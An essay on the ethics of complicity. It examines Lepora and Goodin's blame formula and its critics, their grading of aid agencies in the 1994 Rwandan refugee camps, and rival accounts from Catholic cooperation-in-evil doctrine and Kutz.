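Lepora and Goodin don't need causation to come in degrees. An act can be more or less likely to be necessary even if it either causes the wrong or doesn't, just as some people have a better chance of winning a lottery even though winning is all or nothing. This makes the ratio coherent, but it doesn't show that the ratio measures what matters morally. For the firing squad, a plausible alternative is to ask whether each marksman supplied enough to kill. That test is harder to apply to helpers such as the locksmith, who supplied none of the force in the robbery. For him, it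 is natural to ask what the gang could have done without his help.

A single scale may still be too simple. In *Moore on Complicity and Causality*, a reply to the legal theorist Michael Moore, Gardner argues that accomplices make different types of causal contribution. Encouraging a nervous robber and cutting him a key both help, but there may be no common unit for comparing them. Centrality provides one, namely how often each is necessary, but it leaves out how they differ.

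### Whether blame depends on causation

Some philosophers think blame doesn't depend on causal contribution at all. They think people deserve blame for the motives and intentions behind their acts, especially for showing too little regard for others. If a hundred assassins each press a button intending to kill, each is as blameworthy as an assassin who acts alone. It would be strange to have to settle what causation is before deciding how much to resent them.

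They also discuss a case in which a man sees a child drowning, thinks he could easily save her, and decides not to. He doesn't know the water is full of sharks, which would have stopped him from reaching her. Sartorio holds that the man is not responsible for the death and is therefore less blameworthy. The sceptics reply that the sharks don't make his decision any less callous.

Lepora and Goodin can agree with the sceptics about the sharks. The man could not have known about them, so they do not count in his favour under the foresight standard. Lepora and Goodin disagree with the sceptics about differences that people do know about. Suppose two locksmiths are equally indifferent to robbery, but one knows that only he could make the key, while the other knows that any locksmith in town would make it. For Lepora and Goodin, the first contributes more and so deserves more blame, other things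 being equal.

Most people would probably agree that the first locksmith is worse. But a sceptic could say this is because he showed less regard for the bank's staff, since he knew he could probably have protected them by refusing. Here the two views support the same ranking for different reasons. Lepora and Goodin also consider attitudes, but they grade them separately, by how far the contributor shares the wrongdoer's purposes.

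## Shared purpose and the blame formula

Two locksmiths each cut the same key for a gang they know is planning to rob a bank. One needs the money and doesn't care whether the robbery succeeds. The other hopes the robbery ruins the bank, which took his house. The keys are equally useful, but most people would judge the locksmith with the grudge more harshly. Lepora and Goodin try to capture such differences by asking how a contributor relates to the wrongdoers' plan and to the purposes behind it.

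### Making a plan and taking one

A plan-maker helps to form the plan behind the wrong, while a plan-taker only follows it. *On Complicity and Compromise* compares plan-takers to price-takers, the economists' term for buyers who cannot influence a price. A plan-taker can resent the plan and still follow it, just as a buyer can resent a price and still pay it.

The planner in the pair of nuclear bomb scientists is a plan-maker, and the technician, who works for pay to someone else's specification, is a plan-taker.

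A person who only carries out a plan can matter more to its success than one who helped make it. The technician might be the only person in the country who can make a vital part, while a dozen of the planner's colleagues could have done the planner's share of the work. Lepora and Goodin accept that a pure plan-taker can be essential, and say only that a plan-taker doesn't contribute to forming the plan. Nor does planning separate co-principals from contributors, since a lookout who joined the gang after it had settled every detail is a plan-taker but still one of the robbers.

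### Adopting, accepting and complying

Plan-takers can follow a plan with different attitudes, which Lepora and Goodin discuss under the heading of responsiveness. Someone who adopts a plan makes it their own and tries to make it work. Someone who accepts it does what it requires, perhaps grudgingly, and someone who merely complies does so reluctantly.

Suppose the technician notices a mistake in the drawings that would stop the bomb from exploding. If he has adopted the plan, he warns the designers, and they keep him informed of their changes. If he has only accepted it, he may make the part exactly as drawn. Lepora and Goodin observe that people who merely accept a plan may keep following it even when they can see that doing so defeats its purpose.

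A responsive helper makes the wrong more likely to succeed, which is a good reason to count responsiveness as part of a person's contribution, as the blame formula does. Responsiveness is also evidence of the person's attitude, but that evidence can mislead. A technician who doesn't care about the bomb might correct the drawings because he takes pride in his work or wants another contract.

Responsiveness can also be one-sided. Bazargan-Forward imagines J, who comes across a bank robbery and sees a patrol car approaching. She has a grudge against the bank, so she keeps the police away by pretending to need help. J adapts to what the robbers are doing, but they never learn about her.

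### Degrees of shared purpose

J wants the robbery to succeed because she wants the bank to suffer, while the robbers presumably want the money. She shares only part of their purpose. *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce* (Stanbury, Kerridge and colleagues, 2024) applies Lepora and Goodin's scheme to fertility clinics and lists three parts of shared purpose: how far the purposes overlap, how strong the shared purpose is, and how far it guides what the person does.

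In the book's fifth chapter, Lepora and Goodin illustrate different amounts of overlap with the case of a wife who secretly drugs her husband so that he will sleep while she meets her lover. A doctor prescribes the drugs, knowing why she wants them. If the doctor is the lover, he shares her purpose. If he is a stranger who wants to use the husband for research, he shares her means but not her purpose. If he does it for a huge fee, their purposes don't overlap at all, and he would be delighted if she lost the prescription and had to pay for another. Lepora and Goodin still blame the paid doctor, because they think knowingly and voluntarily contributing is enough for blame. They think sharing the purpose makes it worse.

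Guidance is harder to judge because a person can have a purpose without acting from it. If the locksmith with the grudge cuts keys for anyone who pays, his hatred of the bank made no difference to what he did. One test is whether he would have cut the key without the grudge. But if either the money or the grudge would have been enough on its own, it is unclear which he acted from. Lepora and Goodin recognise this problem and treat shared purpose as a matter of degree.

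Even co-principals need not share all their purposes. Two gunmen can rob a bank together even if one wants money and the other wants revenge on the manager. So how far people share a purpose is a separate question from whether they act together.

### Building the formula

In the sixth chapter of *On Complicity and Compromise*, the pro tanto blame for an act of complicity is a function of four factors: the badness of the principal wrong, the contributor's responsibility, the extent of the contribution and the extent of shared purpose. Calling blame a function of these factors does not specify how to combine them. Reagle gives the formula in this form:

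blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

**Badness** is how bad the principal wrong is, not how much blame the wrongdoer deserves. Lepora and Goodin imagine a scientist who sells the same essential bomb component to two governments. One tests its bomb in the middle of the ocean, and the other drops its on thousands of civilians. Other things being equal, selling to the second is worse.

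**Responsibility** depends on the three conditions for having a case to answer: voluntariness, knowledge of contributing and knowledge of the wrong. If any of them fails completely, responsibility is zero, and so is blame, because the formula multiplies both of its halves by responsibility. Responsibility can also be partial. Reagle describes an engineer whose employer threatens to dismiss her unless she helps build an oppressive system. She has more choice than someone threatened with a gun, but less than someone under no threat.

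**Contribution** covers centrality, proximity, irreversibility and timing, along with planning role and responsiveness.

Shared purpose covers overlap, strength and guidance. The formula adds it, with good reason, instead of multiplying everything together. If the formula were a single product, the doctor who prescribed the drugs only for money would deserve no blame, because his shared purpose is zero.

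### Three bank tellers

Suppose three tellers each open a bank's vault for robbers who probably couldn't have opened it themselves. One acts at gunpoint, and another because her manager, who is secretly helping the gang, threatens to sack her. The third has overheard the plan and leaves the vault unlocked because she wants the robbery to succeed. She has no agreement with the gang. If she did, she would be a co-principal, and the formula wouldn't apply to her.

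The numbers below are invented. Responsibility and contribution run from 0 to 1, shared purpose runs from 0 to 2, and the robbery has a badness of 10.

| Teller | Responsibility | Badness | Contribution | Shared purpose | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At gunpoint | 0 | 10 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Threatened with the sack | 0.5 | 10 | 0.8 | 0 | 4 |
| Willing | 1 | 10 | 0.8 | 2 | 10 |

The willing teller's score is (1 × 10 × 0.8) + (1 × 2) = 10. She would have scored 8 if she had unlocked the vault for a reason unrelated to the robbers' aims. The teller at gunpoint contributed as much as the others, but she had no choice, so both halves of the formula are zero.

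A fourth teller is harder to score. A robber points a gun at her, but she hates the bank and is delighted to open the vault. If the gun makes her act involuntary, she deserves no blame, however much she enjoys it. But if she would have opened the vault without the gun, it is odd for the gun to excuse her. A defender of the formula could say that she acted voluntarily, since the threat isn't why she opened the vault. That seems right, but it means that anyone scoring voluntariness must first work out which purpose guided the act.

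### Why petty theft and massacre count alike

Reagle's version does not multiply shared purpose by the badness of the wrong. On the same scale as before, suppose a petty theft has a badness of 1 and a massacre has a badness of 10,000. A fully responsible helper whose contribution to the theft is 0.5 scores 0.5 if he is indifferent to it and 2.5 if he fully shares the thief's purpose. For the massacre, the corresponding scores are 5,000 and 5,002. Sharing the purpose makes the thief's helper five times as blameworthy but hardly changes the blame of the killers' helper.

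This is the wrong way round, because wanting a village dead is much worse than wanting a stolen umbrella. Choosing a larger scale for shared purpose wouldn't help, because it would still add the same amount to both scores. Someone could instead build the wickedness of the purpose into the shared purpose score, but overlap, strength and guidance don't measure wickedness, since a person can share a trivial purpose as completely and intensely as a terrible one.

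There are at least two ways to repair the formula. The first adds shared purpose to contribution and multiplies the total by badness:

blame = responsibility × badness × (contribution + shared purpose)

The second uses shared purpose to increase the blame for whatever the person contributed:

blame = responsibility × badness × contribution × (1 + shared purpose)

If shared purpose is scored from 0 to 1, fully sharing the wrongdoer's purpose triples the blame for both the theft and the massacre under the first repair, and doubles it under the second.

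The two repairs give very different results when someone with a terrible purpose contributes very little. Bazargan-Forward describes a villain who collects money from hundreds of criminals to hire a hitman, and who raises so much more than needed that no single donation is necessary. Suppose the murder's badness is rated 1,000, and a donor who fully shares the villain's purpose has a contribution rated 0.001. The donor scores 1,001 under the first repair and 2 under the second. An indifferent arms dealer who supplies the only available gun, with a contribution rated 1, scores 1,000 under both.

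The donor does not seem more complicit than the arms dealer, though a score of 2 may look too lenient for someone who paid to have a person killed. The second repair fits better with the rest of Lepora and Goodin's account, because they define complicity as contributing to a wrong. The donor may deserve further blame for wanting the murder, but that is separate from the blame he deserves for how much he helped.

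### The sympathiser

Another difficulty is the robber's cousin who sits at home hoping the raid succeeds. His contribution is zero, so the first half of Reagle's formula is zero. But if he is fully responsible and fully shares the robbers' purpose, the second half gives him a score of 2. By this formula, he seems to deserve blame for complicity in a robbery he did nothing to help.

Lepora and Goodin apply the formula only to acts that could contribute causally to the wrong. They say an act that could not contribute might still be "blameworthy in itself", but not as a contribution. The responsibility factor supports the same conclusion, because it measures responsibility for a contributory act, and the cousin hasn't performed one.

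That deals with the cousin's silent hopes, but not with slight help. Suppose he gives the gang a spare pair of gloves, which have a tiny chance of mattering and count as a contribution of 0.001. His score jumps from zero to 2.01. A petrol station attendant who knows about the robbery but doesn't care scores only 1 for a contribution of 0.1. So the gloves make the cousin about twice as blameworthy as someone who contributed a hundred times as much.

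The second repair avoids this because a tiny contribution then produces only a tiny score. The first repair makes the jump larger for serious wrongs.

### Combining the parts of a contribution

Lepora and Goodin seem to give no rule for combining the parts of the contribution factor. Reagle writes contribution as an unspecified function of six parts, and Stanbury and colleagues list the same six without weights. In their chapter on the Rwandan refugee camps, Lepora and Goodin compare contributions one measure at a time, "other things being equal", which doesn't show how to compare two people when one scores higher on one measure and lower on another.

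Neither multiplying the six parts together nor averaging them works. If we multiplied them, anyone with no role in the planning would have a contribution of zero, including the bomb technician, even if nobody could build the bomb without him. If we averaged them, someone whose act couldn't have affected the wrong would still get credit for the other parts. For example, a man who wrote a detailed plan for a robbery would score highly for planning even if the gang never saw it.

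A better rule would start with centrality, so that an act with no chance of being necessary scores zero, and then adjust the result for the other parts. But we would still have to decide how large each adjustment should be. Suppose the bomb planner has a centrality of 0.5, the technician has a centrality of 0.8, and the only other difference is that the planner helped make the plan. If helping to make the plan doubles a contribution, the planner scores 1 and the technician 0.8. If it adds only a quarter, the planner scores 0.625 and the technician ranks higher. The definition of a plan-maker gives no basis for choosing the correct adjustment.

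This problem is more serious than the one with shared purpose, because no small change to the formula would fix it. Two people could agree on every fact about the scientists and still rank them in opposite orders.

### Using the formula as a checklist

Lepora and Goodin can reply that they never meant people to calculate blame precisely. The publisher of *On Complicity and Compromise* calls the formula a "decision heuristic", a practical aid to judgment. In a mostly admiring review in *Ethics & International Affairs* (2013), Hugo Slim remarks on the book's "penchant for formulas" and calls the framework "a bit clunky", but he thinks it will help people work through their options.

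Stanbury and colleagues use it this way to assess a doctor at a fertility clinic that advertises "add-ons", extra treatments with little or no good evidence behind them. The clinic's board encourages doctors to use them routinely. Stanbury and colleagues ask whether the doctor knows what is happening, how voluntary her part is, how much she contributes and whether she shares the clinic's commercial aims. They conclude that she is complicit even if she doesn't share those aims, and that she contributes significantly, because the clinic can't offer most add-ons without doctors.

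They reach this conclusion without arithmetic, and the questions bring out facts that the word "complicit" alone would hide. But "the clinic needs doctors" doesn't establish that "this doctor contributes significantly". If the clinic could easily replace her, her centrality may be low even though it couldn't run without doctors. A checklist reminds people to ask about contribution, but they can still answer for a whole profession when the question is about one person.

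The checklist is most reliable when one factor decides the case, as it does for the teller at gunpoint, or when two people differ in only one respect. For example, the willing teller is more to blame than one who did the same thing under threat of dismissal, whatever numbers we choose. When the factors conflict, as they do for the bomb scientists, we need weights that the formula doesn't provide, even if we treat it only as a heuristic.

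### Answering for what someone else does

The philosopher Peter French is more worried about the idea behind the formula. In *That Moral Monster, Troubling Matters* (2016), a review essay prompted by the book, he argues that the legal doctrine of complicity has troubling implications for moral responsibility, particularly when it is used to hold one person morally accountable for another's actions or their consequences. He also sees difficulties with the two things criminal law usually requires for guilt, *actus reus* (a guilty act) and *mens rea* (a guilty mind), when complicity is treated as a moral concept.

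The badness factor shows why this might be a problem. Suppose two petrol station attendants each fill a car for a different gang. One gang robs a bank and the other massacres a village. The attendants did the same thing, but the formula multiplies one attendant's blame by the badness of a robbery and the other's by the badness of a massacre.

In their published reply to French and another critic, Steven Ratner, Lepora and Goodin welcome the comments and concentrate on developing the book's approach. The book itself contains the materials for an answer. The guilty act is the contributor's own act of filling the tank, and the guilty mind is the contributor's knowledge, or culpable ignorance, of what the petrol will help someone do. Under the foresight standard, the massacre shouldn't increase either attendant's blame if neither could have known about it. Likewise, selling the bomb component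 to the government that bombed civilians is worse only if the scientist could have foreseen how the two governments would use it.

This answer works only if the badness factor measures the wrong the contributor could have foreseen, which may be less serious than the wrong that took place. An attendant who knew about a planned robbery, but had no reason to expect the gang would kill a guard, would then be to blame for helping with the robbery but not for the killing. Reagle allows for this when he notes that one situation can contain several harms, with the same person playing a different role in each.

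The answer has a drawback, because Lepora and Goodin say their framework evaluates a contribution without considering whether the wrong occurred. So an attendant who knowingly fills a gang's car for a massacre deserves the same blame even if the gang crashes on the way and nobody in the village is hurt. That is a reasonable judgment of how he acted, but it is strange to call it blame for contributing to someone else's wrongdoing when the massacre never happened.

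## How the authors grade aid agencies in the Rwandan refugee camps

Lepora and Goodin apply their method most fully to the refugee camps that formed around Rwanda in 1994. They first discussed the camps in *Grading complicity in Rwandan refugee camps* and returned to them in chapter 7 of *On Complicity and Compromise*. The case is harder than a bank robbery because some helpers saved lives while contributing to a wrong.

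Over about a hundred days from April 1994, the Rwandan army (the FAR) and its allied militias led a genocide that killed between 500,000 and one million people, most of them from the Tutsi minority. A rebel force then defeated the FAR and took power. More than two million people, mainly from the Hutu majority, fled to camps in Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo), Tanzania and Burundi. The FAR had used threats and warnings of rebel revenge to press many of them to leave.

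The defeated army went with the refugees and took control of the camps. It diverted aid, trained recruits, killed opponents and sheltered among the civilians. In July 1994, cholera broke out among the 850,000 refugees at Goma, in Zaire. Lepora and Goodin put the death toll at more than 80,000 in ten days. The aid agencies that responded had to deal with the army's leaders to reach anyone. They could stay and strengthen people who had carried out a genocide, or leave and abandon refugees who desperately needed help.

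### The verdicts

Lepora and Goodin take the principal wrong to be the use of civilians as a human shield for the perpetrators of the genocide. They say explicitly that the agencies were not complicit in the genocide itself. They classify the main parties as follows:

| Party | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders of the FAR and its militias | Co-principals, by co-operation | They made the plan to use the refugees and carried it out |
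| Leaders of the self-proclaimed government in exile | Co-principals, by collusion | They took part in the plan, if only implicitly, and profited from it |
| Journalists at radio stations such as Mille Collines | Co-principals, by co-operation | They approved of the plan and broadcast propaganda that helped it work |
| The Zairian government | Contributor, by collaboration | It let the FAR bring in heavy weapons and helped it deal with countries that supplied more, but it did not itself use the refugees as a shield |
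| UN agencies and aid organisations | Contributors, by complicity simpliciter | They knowingly gave support that helped the FAR control the refugees |

Lepora and Goodin grade the aid agencies by elimination. Feeding and treating refugees is not part of using them as a shield, so the agencies were not co-principals. They also doubt that any agency adopted the FAR's plan or willingly complied with it, so they do not class the agencies as collaborators.

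Connivance seems to fit some of the staff, such as the nurse who said, "I close my eyes and I treat people". But the organisations did more than overlook what the FAR did, because they gave it material help. They knew, or should have known, that supplies would have to pass through the camp leaders, who would keep some for themselves.

The agencies may have been collaborators after all. The bank teller at gunpoint is a collaborator even though she goes along with the robbers' plan unwillingly, and the agencies also reluctantly fitted their work around the FAR. The best reply is that the robbers' plan dictates what the teller does, whereas the agencies had their own plan, which the FAR exploited. That difference is real, but it shrinks when an agency changes how it works to suit the camp leaders.

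Classing the journalists as co-principals is also debatable. Broadcasting propaganda isn't obviously part of using people as a shield, any more than letting artillery across a border is. If the journalists are co-principals because they approved of the plan, their classification depends partly on shared purpose, which Lepora and Goodin otherwise measure separately. A defender could answer that the propaganda gathered the refugees around the army, and that gathering a human shield is part of using one.

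Lepora and Goodin even ask whether some refugees were complicit for following the FAR into exile and staying near it. They are reluctant to blame refugees whom the militias would almost certainly have killed for resisting, but would be more willing to blame anyone who could have left without risk.

### Why the camps' design mattered more than the food

Lepora and Goodin judge that setting up the camps without separating fighters from civilians was definitely essential to the wrong. If the camps had excluded the militias, as international law requires, the FAR could not have hidden behind the refugees or used its authority in the camps to divert aid.

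The decision was also hard to reverse. Once the fighters had settled among the civilians, separating them was practically impossible, and agencies looking for efficient local organisers came to depend on the fighters' leaders. Everyone who entered a camp automatically received refugee status, which nobody could later revoke and which protected them from being sent back to Rwanda. War criminals are not supposed to benefit from that status, but UNHCR, the UN's refugee agency, did not exclude them.

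Two later decisions strengthened the FAR further. As security worsened, UNHCR hired 300 people with the power to arrest suspects, but let the camp leadership choose them. It also asked for lists of people who should receive food. Leaders of the FAR militias compiled these lists, which made food easy to steal.

By contrast, supplying food and water during the cholera epidemic was only potentially essential, and only if the FAR diverted the supplies for military purposes that, in some scenario, it could not have achieved without them. A single agency's supplies might easily not have been necessary in this way, because the FAR could have taken the same supplies from another agency. As with the firing squad, each agency's centrality could then be low even if the FAR depended heavily on all of them together.

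It is less clear who was responsible for the failure to separate the fighters from the refugees. UNHCR's current emergency guidance says that disarming and separating fighters is the job of national authorities, with UNHCR in a supporting role. UNHCR has an interest in assigning the job to others, but it had no army to disarm the FAR. The speed of the refugees' arrival made the task even harder. *How can aid workers help war victims*, a collection of studies by Médecins Sans Frontières' research centre, MSF-CRASH, reports that a million refugees entered Zaire within a few days.

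Lepora and Goodin can accept all this, because an act can be essential to a wrong even if the person had no realistic alternative. The lack of an alternative reduces responsibility, which their blame formula treats separately from contribution. UNHCR presumably had more choice about who picked the police than about the original layout of the camps, so it might deserve more blame for the police and the food lists than for the layout, although the layout contributed more.

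Lepora and Goodin also hold that a special duty increases blame. If a swimmer drowns off a crowded beach, everyone who could have saved her may be to blame, but the lifeguard is more to blame. UNHCR exists to protect refugees, so its position resembles the lifeguard's. The formula has no separate factor for special duties, which fit most naturally under responsibility.

### From blame to justification

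The agencies' contribution earned them pro tanto blame, but this doesn't show that they should have left. Whether they acted rightly depends on what else their aid did. Lepora and Goodin judge this mainly by consequences, because they think anything an agency could do in the camps, including leaving, would be wrong in some way. They count the direct effects of the aid and its indirect effects through the FAR.

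At the height of the epidemic, medical care and clean water could save people who would otherwise have died within days, but this help also strengthened the FAR. Lepora and Goodin conclude that giving medical and logistical support was right on balance, and that the agencies had no duty to withhold it to preserve their own moral integrity. But they don't think good intentions cancel an agency's blame for the harm it does.

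This conclusion applies to an emergency, but the camps lasted about two years. As the cholera receded, the same supplies would have saved fewer lives while the FAR continued to recruit and train. Lepora and Goodin think an agency should refuse to help once the harm of its complicity outweighs the good, and that it can know when this happens only by evaluating the situation carefully. So an agency could have been right to come in July 1994 and to leave a year later.

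If the harm done through the FAR is already among the consequences, subtracting something more for complicity counts that harm against the agency twice. It is better to use the agency's degree of contribution to estimate how much of the FAR's wrongdoing to weigh against the lives saved. Someone who thinks that helping the perpetrators of a genocide is bad apart from its effects would have to give that additional weight.

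### The tortured patient

In the book's other long case, torturers ask a doctor to treat a badly beaten prisoner. Treatment might save his life, but if he recovers, they will probably torture him again. In their article on this dilemma, Lepora and Millum argue that the doctor must find out what the prisoner wants, because only he can decide whether survival is worth more torture. If she treats him because he asks her to, she helps the torturers but shares none of their wrongful intentions, so her complicity is low. This assumes that she would follow his wishes even if the torturers wanted something else. A doctor who treats him only because the torturers pay her is more complicit, because she intends to carry out their orders.

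The *Journal of Medical Ethics* published a symposium on the book, in which the philosopher Henry Shue tested this argument against the psychological torture developed by the CIA. In *Complicity and torture* (2017), Shue accepts that it can be right to contribute to a wrong without sharing its purpose if this can be expected to reduce what the victims suffer. But he gives three reasons why a doctor could rarely do this for the CIA's prisoners:

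- The torture aims to make prisoners regress to a compliant state, so a doctor can't treat what they ask for as their own authentic wishes.
- It relies on disorientation, so the authorities wouldn't let a prisoner build a stable relationship with one doctor.
- The authorities control the situation so completely that the doctor cannot act independently of them.

In a short reply, also called *On complicity and compromise*, Lepora and Goodin concede that a prisoner in this state might fail the usual tests of decision-making capacity. But if the doctor refuses him treatment on that ground, she abandons him without support. Her refusal might also reinforce the torturers' message that he is as helpless as an infant, which would make her complicit in the torture.

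That is a good answer to Shue's first objection. Lepora and Millum also have some evidence against the second. In one case from Guantánamo Bay, a doctor reportedly examined a prisoner more than 25 times and talked with him during more than half of those examinations, though this doesn't show that the prisoner could speak freely. Shue's third objection is the most serious. If a doctor can do only what the torturers allow, she can't follow the prisoner's wishes when they conflict with the torturers' orders, and doing so was supposed to distinguish her from the doctor who works for pay.

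The agencies' case for staying in the camps depended on their being able to help the refugees in ways the FAR did not control. That case was much stronger for running a cholera ward than for supplying food that FAR leaders handed out from their own lists.

### Whether the charge suits aid agencies

Lepora and Goodin use aid workers to illustrate complicity. Calain (2016), in *Response to 'On Complicity and Compromise' by Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin*, connects this choice with a growing body of research on the ethical problems of aid work. These problems sometimes leave staff with a distressing sense of complicity. Calain also admits that the choice might disconcert newcomers to humanitarian ethics.

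Pete Buth and colleagues (2018), several of them from Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), are more critical in *"He who helps the guilty, shares the crime"?* They argue that the charge of complicity encourages "moral narcissism", in which aid workers care more about looking good than about the people they could help. They also argue that the charge does little to help an agency decide whether to stay or leave.

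One of their examples is MSF's work in Myanmar. In 2014, the government told MSF to leave Rakhine state, where the army and others were persecuting the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. MSF was also treating up to 35,000 people with HIV elsewhere in the country. It decided to stay in Myanmar even if it had to suspend its work in Rakhine and stop speaking out about conditions there. Critics called its silence complicity in the killings. Buth and colleagues accept that the silence may have contributed to the killings and that MSF bears some responsibility for that risk. But MSF couldn't decide from this alone whether to give up its HIV patients.

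Lepora and Goodin would agree that calling an agency complicit doesn't settle whether it should leave. Their grading is more useful for deciding how an agency should work if it stays. At Goma, an agency could have asked someone other than the FAR to compile the food lists without closing any clinics. Lepora and Millum give similar advice to a doctor who must certify that a prisoner is fit for interrogation. If the prisoner wants the doctor to protect his life, she should report the heart condition that might kill him and leave out his fears, which the torturers could exploit.

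Buth and colleagues also accuse Lepora and Goodin of sometimes holding agencies responsible for effects they could not have foreseen. This is hard to reconcile with the chapter on Rwanda, where Lepora and Goodin exempt agencies that could not have known their food would strengthen the FAR.

In *Weight(s) of complicity* (2018), Alec Walker and Alex John London reply that ignoring complicity can produce a moral narcissism of its own. They distinguish the risk of harming others from risks to an agency's integrity and to public trust in it. They doubt there is a single best way to weigh these risks, and suggest that agencies with different priorities might do more good than agencies that all follow the same framework. On this view, one agency could reasonably stay at Goma while another left, even if they agreed on every fact. Lepora and Goodin give integrity much less weight, so they would probably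 resist that conclusion if the lives at stake clearly justified staying.

### Comparisons without scores

Lepora and Goodin sort the parties in the camps into classes and compare some of their acts in pairs, but they don't give anyone a numerical score. For example, they say that the radio journalists contributed about as much to the genocide as to the abuse of refugees in the camps. Since genocide is worse, the journalists are more to blame for their part in it, other things being equal.

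This method does not clearly rank the Zairian government against UNHCR, and neither do the classes they fall into. Zaire let an army bring heavy weapons across its border, while UNHCR let that army's leaders choose the camp police and draw up the food lists. UNHCR had a special duty to the refugees, which increases its blame, but it was trying to help them, which reduces its blame. To rank the two, we would need to know how to weigh a special duty against a better purpose, which Lepora and Goodin do not say in the chapter.

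## Two rival ways of grading: by intention and by participation

Lepora and Goodin leave open how to weigh a person's purpose against their contribution. Two other accounts of complicity reduce this difficulty by giving one factor priority. Catholic moral theologians consider first whether the helper intends the wrong, while Christopher Kutz, a legal philosopher at Berkeley, considers first whether the helper intentionally takes part in it.

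### Cooperation in evil

Catholic theologians use "cooperation in evil" to mean helping with someone else's wrongdoing. In one traditional case, a master climbs through a window to rape a young woman, and his servant helps by lending his shoulders, carrying the ladder or opening a door. Some seventeenth-century moralists held that the servant commits no mortal sin if he helps because he fears considerable harm, but Pope Innocent XI condemned that opinion in 1679. In the English text in Catholic Fidelity's *source of catholic dogma 1200-1300*, the feared harms range from expulsion from the house to being "looked upon with savage eyes".

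We can't tell from the condemned opinion why the servant's help is wrong. Perhaps no amount of fear could justify it, or fear of a master's anger isn't enough to justify helping with a rape. Theologians often approach the question through a distinction that Alphonsus Liguori drew in the eighteenth century. In a passage that the Christian ethicist Albino Barrera quotes, Liguori calls cooperation formal if it "concurs in the bad will of the other" and material if it concurs only in the bad act. The servant cooperates formally if he wants the woman raped, and materially if he only wants to keep his job.

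Oderberg (2017), in *Further Clarity on Co-operation and Morality*, defends a modern version of the doctrine, which he thinks is plausible without any religious premises. It uses four distinctions:

| Distinction | What it depends on | In a bank robbery |
|---|---|---|
| Formal or material | Whether the helper intends the wrong | A locksmith cuts a key so that the robbery will succeed, or only for a fee |
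| Immediate or mediate | Whether the helper carries out part of the wrong or only supplies the means or conditions for it | A man empties the tills with the gang, or lends them his car |
| Proximate or remote | How few significant causal steps separate the help from the wrong | A hacker turns off the alarm as the gang arrives, or a shopkeeper sells them gloves the winter before |
| Indispensable or dispensable | How necessary the help is in practice | A clerk is the only person who can give the gang the vault code, or one of several |

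Formal cooperation is always wrong. Oderberg thinks immediate cooperation is always wrong too, so a man who joins in a gang rape only because he fears the gang still acts wrongly. In the remaining cases, where someone supplies the means for a wrong without intending it, proximity and indispensability determine how strong a reason the helper needs.

Oderberg bases this on the principle of double effect, which covers acts that have both a good and a bad effect. Such an act is permissible only if it meets four conditions:

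- The act is permissible in itself.
- The person foresees the bad effect but doesn't intend it.
- The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
- The good effect is important enough to justify allowing the bad one.

For a helper, the bad effect is the other person's wrongdoing. The reluctant servant meets the first condition because holding a ladder is normally permissible, and the second because he doesn't want the rape to happen. He meets the third because he keeps his place in the house by obeying his master, whether or not the rape takes place.

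Oderberg illustrates the third condition with Tom, who gives a trafficker money for a boat and is to get double the sum back from the proceeds. Tom disapproves of trafficking, but his profit depends on it, so his help is wrong however much he needs the money. The same condition separates the bank clerk who sells the vault code for a cut of the takings from a locksmith whom the gang pays in advance. Lepora and Goodin have no such rule and could only say that the clerk shares more of the robbers' purpose, since he needs the robbery to succeed.

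The fourth condition is the hardest to apply. Oderberg describes two extreme cases. Michael supplies an essential weapon for a murder to avoid mild embarrassment in front of his gang, which is far too weak a reason. Jenny, a council employee, gets a shredder repaired so that her boss can destroy evidence of a petty offence. Her reason is easily strong enough, because her boss will dismiss her if she refuses and could have asked several other people. The servant is much closer to Michael, because rape is a very serious wrong and holding the ladder is close to it. Savage looks can't justify holding it, but a threat to kill him might. Oderberg advises anyone in doubt to play safe.

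### Good motives and bad intentions

The doctrine is strictest with people who intend a wrong for a good reason. Watt (2021) explains in *Cooperation in evil or complicity in evil?* that intention comes first because morality is about "the contents of the heart" and not directly about results. She considers someone who advises a violent criminal to shoot only at the legs. The adviser wants to prevent a death, but he also intends the criminal to carry out a wrongful shooting, so he cooperates formally and acts wrongly. On Watt's view, he could instead tell the criminal what not to do, such as "don't aim at the head", without intending any shooting.

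This distinction suits the case of the doctor who told a soldier to use condoms if he committed rape. She could have meant that he must not do it without one, or that he should go ahead as long as he had one. Since she was certain he had a duty not to rape anyone, only the first reading fits. A doctor who gave the same advice because she wanted the rape to happen would be doing something quite different, even if the effects were identical. The doctrine appeals largely because it can explain that difference.

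It is less helpful for grading people who don't intend the wrong. Oderberg applies it to the owners of Hobby Lobby, an American chain of craft shops, who refused to pay for insurance that covered contraceptives they believed would destroy embryos. The US Supreme Court ruled in their favour in 2014. Oderberg assumes for the sake of argument that they were right about the contraceptives. He classifies paying for the insurance as material, mediate and fairly proximate cooperation, and as dispensable because employees could easily have got contraceptives in other ways. Its being dispensable made paying easier to justify, as did the heavy fines for refusing, but he concludes that the gravity of the wrong and the owners' closeness to it mattered more.

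Someone who accepted all of Oderberg's premises could give more weight to the fines and reach the opposite conclusion. Like Lepora and Goodin, Oderberg gives no weights, and he cites Aristotle's advice not to expect more precision than a subject allows. Putting intention first reduces the number of cases that need weighing, but it doesn't show how to weigh the rest.

### Taking part without making a difference

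In *Complicity*, Kutz starts from the view that groups produce the most important harms of modern life, and that individual members rarely make a difference to whether they occur. If people are accountable only for the effects they produce themselves, nobody is accountable for the harms they cause together.

*Individual Complicity in Collective Wrongdoing* (Lawson 2011) gives the example of three people who together stab a man to death. Any two of the wounds would have killed him, but one alone would not have, so each attacker's blow was neither sufficient nor necessary for his death.

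Kutz's solution is to hold people accountable for what they intentionally take part in. A participatory intention is an intention to do one's part in something a group does together. Suppose two friends are going on a picnic, and one buys the cheese while the other buys the wine. Each is the sole author of one purchase, but they share authorship of the picnic. By the same reasoning, someone who intentionally takes part in a wrong is accountable for the whole wrong, "independently of the actual difference I make".

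Kutz makes this intention easy to have. Other philosophers, such as Margaret Gilbert and Michael Bratman, reserve joint action for people who respond to one another, as two people do when they match their pace on a walk. Kutz requires only that each person means to do a part and that their ideas of the goal overlap. No one has to want the group to succeed. He wants his account to cover employees who say they are just doing their jobs, and members of crime syndicates that split up the work so that each person knows very little.

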